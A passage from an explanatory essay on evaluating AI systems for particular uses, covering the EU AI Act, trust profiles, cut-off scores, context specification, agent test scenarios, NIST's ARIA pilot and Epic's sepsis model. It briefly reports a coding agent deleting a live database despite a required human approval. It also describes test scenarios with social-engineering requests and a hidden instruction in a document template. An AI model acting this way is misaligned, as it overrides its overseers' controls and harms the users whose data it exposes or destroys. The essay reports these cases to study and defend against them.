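The EU AI Act addresses this problem by making developers consider some uses they didn't intend. It starts from the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use" (quoted in Springlex's annotated copy of the law, *Article 9 Risk management system*). The provider sets this out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 3(13) adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, staff might scan a handwritten letter because it's the only one they have.

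These definitions shape the duties on risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended, and evaluate the risks that may arise from foreseeable misuse. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risks to be acceptable. According to *Risk Management*, a guide to the article by the company Bauer Group, providers must test the system against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 9(8) requires those thresholds to suit the intended purpose.

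The use also determines whether these duties apply. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers of use: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. The same language model could be used in products in different tiers. A song recommender would normally be minimal-risk and have few duties. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which lists sensitive fields of use. A diagnostic tool is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must check before sale.

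The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Provisions | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and biometrics | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
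| Systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls this a significant postponement. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Other parts of the Act are already in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the first bans on harmful practices have applied since February 2025.

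According to the amendment, the delay is partly due to technical standards that were not ready. Those standards matter because the Act gives no minimum figure for accuracy or robustness, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. The Act requires minimum levels that depend on the use, but until the standards are ready, providers largely set those levels themselves. Poretschkin and colleagues had already objected that the 2021 draft left a wide margin of discretion.

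Providers also have considerable power over the starting point, because they write the intended purpose. Under the amendment, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component intended only for convenience or better performance doesn't qualify, even inside a product that safety law covers. However, under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

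### Profiles that leave the decision open

Some evaluators agree that a good score on one dimension shouldn't hide a bad score on another, but don't want to set the cut-offs for other people. They publish each dimension's score separately and let whoever makes the decision weigh them.

#### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents such a profile, developed at US national laboratories. An expert identifies the user and the task, then places the system at one of four levels on each of five dimensions. At level 1, developers have not properly addressed the dimension. At level 2 they have taken basic steps, at level 3 their work is systematic, and at level 4 it is comprehensive. A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level.

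The researchers tried the model on two AI systems, each with its own task. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, answered questions about nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. A set of PhaseNet models picked out the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor data for an analyst detecting seismic events in Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT for nuclear science | PhaseNet for Italian earthquakes |
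|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The performance level describes how well people know the system's performance, not how good it is. PhaseNet reached level 3 because researchers had measured it on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. Its recall, the share of wave arrivals it finds, was 0.80 ± 0.05. It would have reached level 3 with the same quality of testing even if it had found only half of the arrivals. ChatGPT did well on general science questions, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science. The only public dataset Steinmetz and colleagues found on the subject had 100 questions.

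ChatGPT scores 2.0 on average and PhaseNet 1.6, but the comparison doesn't help either analyst because the systems do different jobs. Each analyst needs to compare the profile with the demands of their own task. A curious student might accept ChatGPT's level 2 for safety and security, while an analyst who works with confidential reports might require level 3, where only trusted parties can see a user's questions. Steinmetz's team suggest that developers use the model to specify such requirements, and they consider level 1, 2 or 3 the right target in many cases. Once a user specifies the level the task needs, the profile becomes a set of minimum requirements.

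#### The unified framework of September 2026

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a profile with eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. The profile also covers AI agents and models that handle images or sound. Evaluators use tests that suit the type of system, then convert each result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent).

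Each score comes with a confidence interval, which shows how much the average would vary across different samples of test items. Evaluators estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the items they have. If they have no suitable test for a dimension, they mark it "not applicable" instead of giving it a zero, so readers can tell missing evidence from a bad result.

The framework also includes a few fixed limits. If an agent takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time, its safety band falls to 0 and evaluators flag it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions. Its oversight band can't rise above 1 unless it waits for confirmation before at least 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions. Evaluators also discard a benchmark result if their measure of overlap between the test material and the training data reaches 0.40.

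Evaluators may combine the bands into an overall score for a particular decision, but they must declare the weights before scoring and justify them by the intended use. The framework has no default weights. Evaluators can also add tests for a particular use, such as checking whether a personal-care agent calls a human when someone is in distress. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in different deployment settings or adjusted its thresholds to particular uses.

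### Whether cut-offs are any less arbitrary than weights

A limit of 45 for medical letters is as much a judgement as a weight of 25% for privacy. Raza's default bands show that limits can look odd when they don't depend on the use. For most scores where higher is better, 0.80 or above counts as excellent, so a diagnostic tool that is right 81% of the time gets the same band as one that is right 99% of the time. If unsafe actions follow the default bands for rates where lower is better, an agent that acts unsafely 19% of the time is rated adequate and one that does so 20% of the time is rated unacceptable, though a bank would probably refuse to use either.

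Supporters of minimum requirements can accept this criticism, since it applies to limits that ignore the setting. They can add that limits are easier to discuss than weights. A hospital's doctors can say whether they would tolerate one wrong dose in a thousand letters, but they may not know whether reliability deserves 20% or 30% of a score. The Fraunhofer catalogue also calls for someone in the organisation to confirm the final judgement and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

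A low rating deserves more suspicion, because the assessor then stops examining that dimension. The catalogue gives personalised advertising as an example of a low protection requirement for fairness. Yet a system that showed advertisements for engineering jobs mainly to men could affect who applied for them. If an assessor rates the fairness requirement for such a system as low, no later step of the fairness assessment will reveal the mistake.

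A buyer who is unsure where to set a minimum can move it and see whether the list of passing models changes, as with weights. On the DecodingTrust scores, Llama-2 is the only model that passes with any toxicity minimum above 47 and up to 80, so the exact figure within that range doesn't affect the result. The exact figure matters more for machine ethics. With a minimum of 50, Falcon passes with 50.3 and Vicuna fails with 48.2, so moving the minimum by two points in either direction would change which models pass.

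### Near misses and gross failures

A system that just misses a minimum gets the same result as one that fails badly. GPT-3.5 scored 47 for toxicity and RedPajama scored 18, and both fail a minimum of 50. The maturity model has the same problem between its levels. PhaseNet's developers had identified sources of bias and measured bias in the data, but had not measured robustness, so they stayed at level 1 for bias and robustness, the same level as developers who had considered neither.

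The obvious remedy is to publish how far each system is from the minimum along with whether it passed. Steinmetz and colleagues let assessors note which criteria a system has met at higher levels, and under the Fraunhofer catalogue, assessors record each shortfall before they judge the remaining risk. This information can help a buyer even when every candidate fails. For example, no DecodingTrust model passes if the minimum is 50 for both toxicity and machine ethics. But GPT-3.5 misses by only 3 points on toxicity, while Llama-2 misses by more than 9 on machine ethics.

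Even the distance from the minimum can mislead if the score is itself an average. GPT-3.5's toxicity score of 47, which misses the minimum by 3 points, combines about 78 under ordinary instructions with about 17 under a jailbreak. The model therefore passes comfortably for a company that can reliably prevent jailbreaks, but fails by a wide margin for one that can't. A buyer who wants to keep high scores from offsetting low ones should set a minimum for each condition that matters, not just for the dimension as a whole.

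Uncertainty makes cases close to the limit harder to judge. PhaseNet's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, so it clearly meets a minimum of 0.70 and clearly misses one of 0.90, but it may or may not meet one of 0.78. A cautious buyer could require the whole interval to lie above the minimum and ask for more tests when it doesn't. More tests narrow the interval. If an agent acts unsafely in 15 of 100 independent test actions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%, which includes Raza's limit of 20%. With 150 unsafe actions in 1,000, it runs from about 13% to 17%, so the agent is clearly below the limit.

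### When no system passes, or several do

A profile gives a buyer no reason to prefer a system with band 4 for fairness and band 2 for oversight over one with the reverse. If both systems meet the buyer's minimum for each dimension, a weighted score can decide between them. The weights do less harm at that stage because neither system has an intolerable weakness. Raza's rule that evaluators must declare their weights beforehand would stop the buyer from choosing weights to suit a favourite.

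Minimum requirements are harder to apply when every system fails them, because a strict limit can rule out a tool that would still improve on what people do now. If a hospital rejects the translation tool because it scores 40, the doctor may have to rely on a patient's relative to explain the letter, or may not be able to use the letter at all. Evaluators can allow for this by measuring how well current practice performs and setting the minimum at or slightly above that level. But this won't work for every risk, since a hospital that already leaks records shouldn't accept a new system merely because it leaks slightly fewer.

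Finally, a minimum protects people only from the failures that its metric can detect. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human version. If the translation of a long letter drops the "not" from "the patient should not stop taking the blood thinner", the score barely changes. Raising the minimum from 45 to 55 wouldn't reliably catch that mistake. The hospital would need a test for reversed instructions and wrong doses, and to design one, it would have to find out how its doctors use the letters.

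## The case for designing the measurement from the setting

To write a useful test for the translated letters, the hospital has to know how its staff use them. A wrong dose may do no harm if a doctor only checks the letter for past heart surgery, but it could kill someone if a nurse copies the doses into the prescribing system. The translation and its BLEU score are the same in both cases, so changing the score's weight or raising the minimum wouldn't separate the harmless use from the dangerous one.

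Some researchers therefore want the setting to determine what evaluators measure, as well as how they use the results. In their view, changing the weights or adding minimum requirements cannot make up for tests that measured the wrong things.

Proponents also want to evaluate more than the system itself. *Reality Check* (2025), by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, contrasts benchmarks, which test a model or system, with field testing, which can examine the "contextual unit", meaning the behaviour that develops as people use AI in a particular setting. For example, a doctor who has read fifty good AI translations may stop checking the doses against the original letter. Fixed prompts can't reveal this habit because they test only the software. *Reality Check* adds that field-test questions are less likely to leak into a model's training data, since it is hard to predict what thousands of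 testers will type.

### Context specification

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a method for turning people's concerns about a system into things an evaluator can observe. Stakeholders say what matters to them. Evaluators turn each concern into a construct (the concept an evaluation is meant to measure, such as over-reliance), then look for indicators of it. They define the construct before they choose any metric.

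Holmes and colleagues argue that evaluations without this groundwork go wrong in three ways. First, evaluators may attribute effects to the model that have other causes. If a company's new employees are worse after it adopts a screening tool, the cause may be the tool, but it may also be a quota that makes the staff rush. Second, evaluators may rely on a measure that looks rigorous but no longer reflects what people care about. For example, a translation can score well on BLEU even if it omits the word "not". Third, managers may base decisions on figures that don't reliably predict later outcomes. A small gap between groups in a model's predictions, for instance, may not show who gains or loses once people act on them.

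Evaluators start by gathering information from interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. A language model can summarise policies, logs and job advertisements. It is much less useful for learning about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure, which rarely appear in documents, so evaluators usually have to ask the people who do the work.

They then group and filter the concerns, define the constructs, and describe a linking mechanism for each, meaning a plausible path from the system's behaviour to an outcome. They also sort the evidence they need into what they can learn from the system's outputs and what they can learn only by watching people use it. The resulting document, called a Context Brief, describes what the tests have to capture, for use by whoever designs them. It contains no final metrics or pass marks.

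#### The rail operator's hiring tool

The paper illustrates the method with an imagined, publicly owned rail operator that has 1,000 employees and is hiring rail operations controllers in 20 regions. The jobs are critical to safety, and the staff who screen the many applications are short of time. The operator is considering a tool that ranks applicants and a chatbot that answers the screeners' questions about them.

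The first two columns below give the paper's concerns and constructs. The third suggests indicators for illustration.

| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per shortlist, including corrections |
| Do employees over-rely on it and lose critical skills? | Over-reliance | Share of the tool's wrong rankings that screeners accept |
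| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Share of disputed decisions that screeners have to answer for |
| Who consistently benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for each group, before and after the tool arrives |

Over-reliance shows why the intermediate steps matter. According to the sample Context Brief, screeners can accept, override or escalate a ranking, but they are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The brief suggests several ways this could lead to bad hires. Screeners under time pressure may go along with the ranking, and a chatbot's summary may influence how they see a candidate. The tool may also select for the wrong qualities, because its ranking may not reflect the ability to manage disruption on the railway, which a controller needs.

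The brief then lists what nobody knows yet: how often screeners override the tool, whether they move candidates up or down when they do, whether they read the summary before or after the application, and whether anyone records the overrides.

An override rate alone would be a poor indicator. Suppose the tool assesses 100 applicants and gets 10 wrong, and screeners override it five times. If all five overrides correct mistakes, the screeners have caught half of the errors and 95% of the final decisions are right. If all five change correct assessments, the screeners have caught none and only 85% are right. The tool is 90% accurate and the override rate is 5% in both cases. To tell them apart, the operator needs an independent judgement of the applicants, perhaps from experienced controllers who haven't seen the ranking.

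This kind of evaluation can also help operators find remedies outside the software. If screeners who read the summary first tend to repeat the opinion in it, the operator could make them read the application first. Benchmarking the ranking model would only give the operator reason to improve the model.

#### What the example leaves open

The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues report no trial of the method. They leave its use in real deployments to future work, so the paper offers no evidence that a Context Brief leads to better decisions than an ordinary meeting with the HR department.

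The result also depends on who takes part. The paper's longer table counts the job applicants among the people affected, but the sample brief lists only the screeners, the hiring manager and an operations representative. A team working from that brief could easily learn a lot about saving time but very little about rejected applicants. Office politics can also narrow what the team learns by limiting what people will say or allow in writing. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge this and add that many organisations lack the skills the method requires and keep incomplete or outdated records.

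Specifying the context doesn't settle disagreements between the people consulted, either. If the tool halves the screeners' work but rejects more good applicants from one region, the operator still has to weigh one effect against the other or set a limit on the second. The earlier arguments about weights and minimum requirements still apply, though they now concern measurements that matter to the operator.

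The method allows general tests. Holmes and colleagues accept that fixed tests are clearer and easier to reproduce. They also accept that these tests may be enough for behaviour that doesn't depend on people, such as whether the tool gives identical applications the same rank. They would use observation where a linking mechanism depends on someone's habits or workload.

### Matching the test cases to real conditions

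An evaluator who knows what to measure must still decide which cases to test. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice is the main weakness of current tests for AI agents. They examined seven well-known benchmarks and judged that none meaningfully covered social context, such as emotional pressure from a user. Each benchmark tests one kind of difficulty at a time, but in real work a tool may fail while an impatient manager is demanding an answer.

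Their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework treats trustworthiness as an average over the situations an agent will actually meet. If P is the distribution of real situations, and m(a, s) is how well agent a does in situation s, then its trustworthiness is the expected value

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from P

The result is a profile of five scores, for reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical alignment, and operational integrity, which includes staying within a budget and recovering from errors. Evaluators can't test every situation, so they estimate the profile from a set of scenarios, giving each a weight w(s):

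estimated T(a) = Σ w(s) m(a, s) / Σ w(s)

These weights apply to situations, unlike the weights on dimensions discussed earlier. If they match how often each situation occurs, the formula estimates average performance in use, much as Zhao's operational profile does. Evaluators can also assess risk by giving more weight to situations where a failure would be serious.

#### Rare and costly events

Qi and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, including the records of more than a thousand users, although its instructions required a person to approve any change. Failures like this are rare enough for an ordinary test to miss and serious enough to outweigh hundreds of small successes.

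Suppose an office assistant receives 10,000 requests, 10 of which would send a confidential file to an outsider if carried out. Agent A fails on 1% of the routine requests but never sends the file. Agent B fails on 0.5% of the routine requests but sends the file every time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine failures | About 100 | About 50 |
| Leaked files | 0 | 10 |
| All failures, counted equally | About 100 | About 60 |
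| Total if a leak counts 5 times as much | About 100 | About 100 |
| Total if a leak counts 100 times as much | About 100 | About 1,050 |

Agent B looks better if we count failures, but far worse if leaks do serious harm. A random sample of requests might never reveal the difference, since 100 random requests have about a 90% chance of including no dangerous ones. Evaluators therefore have to include dangerous requests on purpose, then give them less weight if they want to estimate average performance.

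Qi and colleagues suggest dividing the possible situations into regions, by task, tools, social sensitivity and severity, for example. Evaluators would estimate how common each region is and how much damage a failure there would do, using deployment logs, incident reports and expert judgement. They would then look for the set of scenarios, Q, with the highest value of

α × coverage(Q) + β × risk(Q) + η × combined pressures(Q) − γ × redundancy(Q)

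The Greek letters in the formula are weights for each aim. Qi's team present the formula as a design principle and don't give fixed values for the weights, so two careful evaluators could choose different tests for the same office.

#### The test on 13 systems

To try out the framework, Qi's team built 100 scenarios in which agents could search documents, query a database, read and write files, and send messages. In one, a user says the legal department wants confidential material sent to an outside auditor. In another, a document template contains a hidden instruction to the agent. Each scenario has a severity from 1 to 5, and a system's risk-weighted failure is the total severity of the scenarios it fails divided by the total severity of all 100.

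The 13 systems scored between 0.153 and 0.587, where lower is better. They handled harmless requests well, and ten had a perfect or near-perfect record on reliability scenarios. They did much worse on safety, where the median system passed only 5 of the 22 scenarios. The paper says that GLM-5 alone passed more than half of the safety scenarios, but its table shows that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Large-2 did too.

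The researchers then added two safeguards to every system. One marked everything a tool returned as untrusted data, and the other blocked risky actions that would need a person's confirmation. They had designed both after studying the failures of a single small model. All 13 systems improved, but by very different amounts.

| System | Risk-weighted failure without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
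| GLM-5 | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.462 | 0.443 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.481 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.587 | 0.358 |

Qwen3-32B did slightly better than GPT-oss-120B without the safeguards but far worse with them. This is because most of its failures came from users who asked directly for something forbidden, and a warning about untrusted documents doesn't help with that. A company that planned to use the safeguards but tested the systems without them could have bought the wrong one. This is good evidence for testing the system as deployed instead of the model alone.

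It is weaker evidence for the framework's main demand, because the 100 scenarios don't represent any real office. The researchers wrote them by hand, included at least 14 for each of the five properties, and weighted them by severity without estimating how often they occur. A company therefore can't use the risk-weighted failure of 0.153 to predict how much harm to expect. The severity scale also runs only from 1 to 5, so the worst failure counts just five times as much as the mildest, which would leave agents A and B tied. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic test is less realistic and say the next step is to use deployment logs. A company that hasn't yet deployed an agent would have to borrow logs from similar work or guess.

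### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme goes further by evaluating applications together with their users, in what its *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes as simulated deployment contexts. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each was a chatbot for at least one of the three tasks introduced earlier (television guide, meal planner and travel assistant).

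Each application went through three types of test, which answer different questions.

- Model testing checks whether the application and its safeguards work as the developer claims. NIST used three fixed prompts for the television guide, eight for the meal planner and five for the travel assistant.
- Red teaming looks for the conditions in which the safeguards fail. Testers tried, for example, to get the travel assistant to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
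- Field testing looks at what people come across in ordinary use and how they react to it. Testers planned a meal or trip of their own, or asked about a series they liked, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire, which included how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

#### Everyday tasks as stand-ins

The three tasks are proxies for more serious risks. Schwartz and colleagues explain in the pilot plan that a plot spoiler stands in for information that an application must protect, such as instructions involving dangerous biological materials. The meal planner represents the risk that a system works less well for some groups of people, and the travel assistant represents the risk that a system states falsehoods confidently. Proxies let NIST avoid testing with real personal data and reuse the same test environment for years.

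Television spoilers are a better substitute for dangerous information, such as a recipe for a toxin, in red teaming than in field testing. Red teamers try hard to extract the secret in either case. In field testing, however, viewers don't want the spoiler, whereas a person asking about toxins may want exactly what the system should withhold. The field test can show how often an application reveals something by accident, but not how it responds to an ordinary user who keeps asking for it.

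The pilot also examined separate sessions, and its plan leaves modelling users over time to later evaluations. It therefore couldn't have detected a doctor who stops checking translations after fifty good ones.

ARIA falls between a general benchmark and a test designed for one workplace. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that the pilot focused on harms that could arise in many sectors. The article adds that future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

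#### What counted as a broken rule

To identify what had gone wrong in each conversation, seven annotators in the pilot made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, including 964 risk assessments. One of the risk questions was whether the application had violated a guardrail. A guardrail in ARIA specifies both what an application must withhold and what it must provide, so a television guide would violate it by giving away an ending or by refusing to discuss any episode.

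NIST published the annotators' answers before and after calibration, which is meant to get annotators to apply the same standard.

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | None listed |
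| Total | 964 | 267 |

Before calibration, more than a third of the judgements were neither a yes nor a no. Among the clear answers, the share reporting a violation fell from 29% before calibration to 18% afterwards. A buyer who accepts violations in at most 20% of cases would reject the first figure but accept the second.

The totals differ so much that the fall can't be attributed to calibration alone. The smaller set may have contained easier or milder dialogues, and the published counts don't show how many individual judgements changed. Still, they show that realistic conversations are hard to score. A benchmark with an answer key avoids most of this difficulty, but it can only include questions whose answers can be fixed in advance.

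#### How the score trees work

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). The index uses measurement trees, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines as trees in which every point summarises the points below it by a stated rule. Individual answers are at the bottom and the overall score is at the top, so a reader who doubts the score can trace it back to the answers that produced it.

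The overall score depends on the shape of the tree as well as the data. For example, four answers might have the values 1, 3, 2 and 2. If an evaluator groups the 1 with the 3 and the two 2s together, both groups average 2, and so does the whole tree. If the 1 forms one group and the other three answers form another, the groups average 1 and 2.33, and the overall mean falls to 1.67. The second grouping gives the first answer half of the total weight, although nobody set a weight.

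NIST published example trees for three of the pilot's combinations of application and task. According to Greenberg and colleagues, the trees draw on the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. Application A, the travel assistant, used a proprietary model. Application B, the television guide, used an openly released model, and application C, the meal planner, used an openly released model with further training. The trees score the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, from 0 to 10, so a higher score is worse.

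| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
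| **Published overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| Plain mean of the three test types | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The method in *Branching Out* takes the mean at the lower levels, with the median as an option in field testing, and the maximum at the top. If M, R and F are the scores for model testing, red teaming and field testing, then

overall risk = max(M, R, F)

The travel assistant's five annotation indicators for the fixed prompts were 0, 0, 3.00, 0 and 0.62, which average 0.72. In red teaming, the annotators' 3.52 and the testers' 2.24 average 2.88. In field testing, 3.06 and 1.67 average 2.36. Red teaming gave the worst result, so the overall score is 2.88.

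Taking the maximum prevents a good result in one type of test from hiding a bad result in another, much like the worst-dimension rule. A plain mean would have given the travel assistant 1.99 and the meal planner 4.16. But the levels below use averages, so a good score on one indicator can offset a bad score on another without limit.

#### Hidden weights in the trees

In red teaming, the annotators' ratings and the testers' answers each make up half of the score. For the travel assistant and the meal planner, the annotators' half contains eight indicators and the testers' half only two. The testers' question about how relevant the replies were therefore counts for a quarter of the score, while the annotators' judgement of whether the application broke its guardrail counts for a sixteenth. This weighting seems odd for a test meant to break the guardrails.

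The television guide's score depends on a less visible choice, whether to combine risk scores by median or by mean. Field testers gave it a risk score of 5.00 for unhelpfulness, for incompleteness and for leaving them dissatisfied, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The printed figures match the median of these five values, 5.00, rather than the mean, 3.33. With the mean, field testing would score 3.46 instead of 4.29, and red teaming would determine the overall score, at 3.55.

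The guide's users reported no spoilers and mainly found it unhelpful, but a reader who saw only the score of 4.29 might suppose that it often gave away plots. However, the annotators gave the same field tests a risk score of 3.26 for guardrail violations. Perhaps the users didn't recognise spoilers for episodes they hadn't seen, or perhaps the guide withheld things it should have told them, which the question they were asked about spoilers didn't cover.

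On the indicator for superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Such close agreement between three different chatbots is surprising, and it may reflect how NIST gathered or summarised a small number of annotations more than it reflects the chatbots themselves.

#### The meal planner's high score

The meal planner's overall score came from its fixed prompts, the least realistic of the three tests. It scored 6.30 on those prompts and 2.80 in field testing, and Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated, automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. Some of the prompts would be strange without an earlier conversation, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant"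 and then asks for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If users overlooked ingredients that could make them ill, 2.80 dangerously understates the risk and the maximum is the right rule, but if the prompts were unrealistic, 6.30 is a false alarm. The tree shows where the scores disagree, but someone would have to read the dialogues to find out why. The small number of prompts adds to the problem, because taking the maximum lets the noisiest of the three tests set the overall score.

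Another reason for NIST's warning against comparing the three applications, according to Greenberg and colleagues, is that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot plan also barred participants from advertising the results. The trees could help each developer find faults in its own application but couldn't show a buyer which of the three was best.

### From a pilot to a general method

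NIST has since turned to helping other organisations build such evaluations. In September 2026, it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, in which Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues set out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an application. NIST's publication list included no later version in late November.

The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 is broader, covering everything from simple statistical models to agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST describes the finished assessment as a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. The draft illustrates the method with an example assessment. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026 and does not appear to have published a revised version yet.

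Marks (2026) lists the method's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, a commentary for compliance staff. The tasks in the right-hand column illustrate how the stages apply to the hospital's translation tool.

| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | State that staff must be able to act safely on a translated letter |
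| Define and construct | Define a dangerous error, then design tests for wrong doses and lost negations |
| Apply and measure | Run the tests and watch nurses work with real letters |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Decide what the results support, and what nobody has tested |

Much as in context specification, the organisation's objectives come first and the metrics later. According to Marks, the draft also warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being useful when it becomes a target. A developer who trains a translation model to raise its BLEU score may get a higher score without making the letters any safer. To address this, the draft proposes combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

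But letting organisations choose their own objectives makes it easy for them to avoid bad news. A hospital that has already paid for the translation tool could define success as faster reading, measure that carefully, and never count the wrong doses. A fixed benchmark is harder to manipulate this way because outsiders choose the questions. Marks would have compliance staff ask why the organisation chose its measurements and what it didn't test. Those questions help only if the person asking can delay the purchase, or at least share the answers with the doctors and nurses who will use the tool.

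## Whether general results hold in a particular setting

A hospital could skip much of the work of studying its own setting if a published score accurately predicted how a system would perform on its wards. Supporters of general scores expect that it often will. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmarks as stand-ins, needed because nobody can test a system on every input in every place it is used, and valuable to the extent that they predict performance in practice.

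Those who start from the deployment setting expect general results not to hold there. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that differences in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work can determine whether a deployment succeeds. They call this variation "user entropy" and object that benchmarks treat it as noise.

A general result may carry over to a new setting in one respect and not in another. The better of two systems may still be better in a new hospital even if both do worse there. Or a system may score the same as before but not be good enough, because the new hospital requires better performance. A buyer choosing between two systems mainly needs the ranking to hold, while a buyer deciding whether to use any system needs to know how well it will perform. Medicine has some of the best evidence on both rankings and performance levels,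 because hospitals usually find out later which patients were ill.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83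 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught the other 843 with 6,971 alerts, so about one alert in eight was right. In most of those 843 cases, doctors had given antibiotics in time anyway. Treatment was late in only 183, or one for every 38 alerts. That last figure is the closest to what a hospital wants to know, and it had to be measured at Michigan because it depends on how quickly doctors there act without the model.

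The setting explains only part of the drop in AUC. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had defined sepsis differently, using billing codes that the Michigan team considered imprecise. Evaluators who define sepsis differently could get different results from the same patients.

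The model's performance also varies with a hospital's mix of patients. A later study found that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In outside tests, its AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports.

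The same meta-analysis found much better results for another Epic product, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Across five studies, its pooled AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site. A developer's figure can therefore hold reasonably well elsewhere, but a buyer who had seen only Epic's figures for the two products could not have told which one would.

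#### The second version

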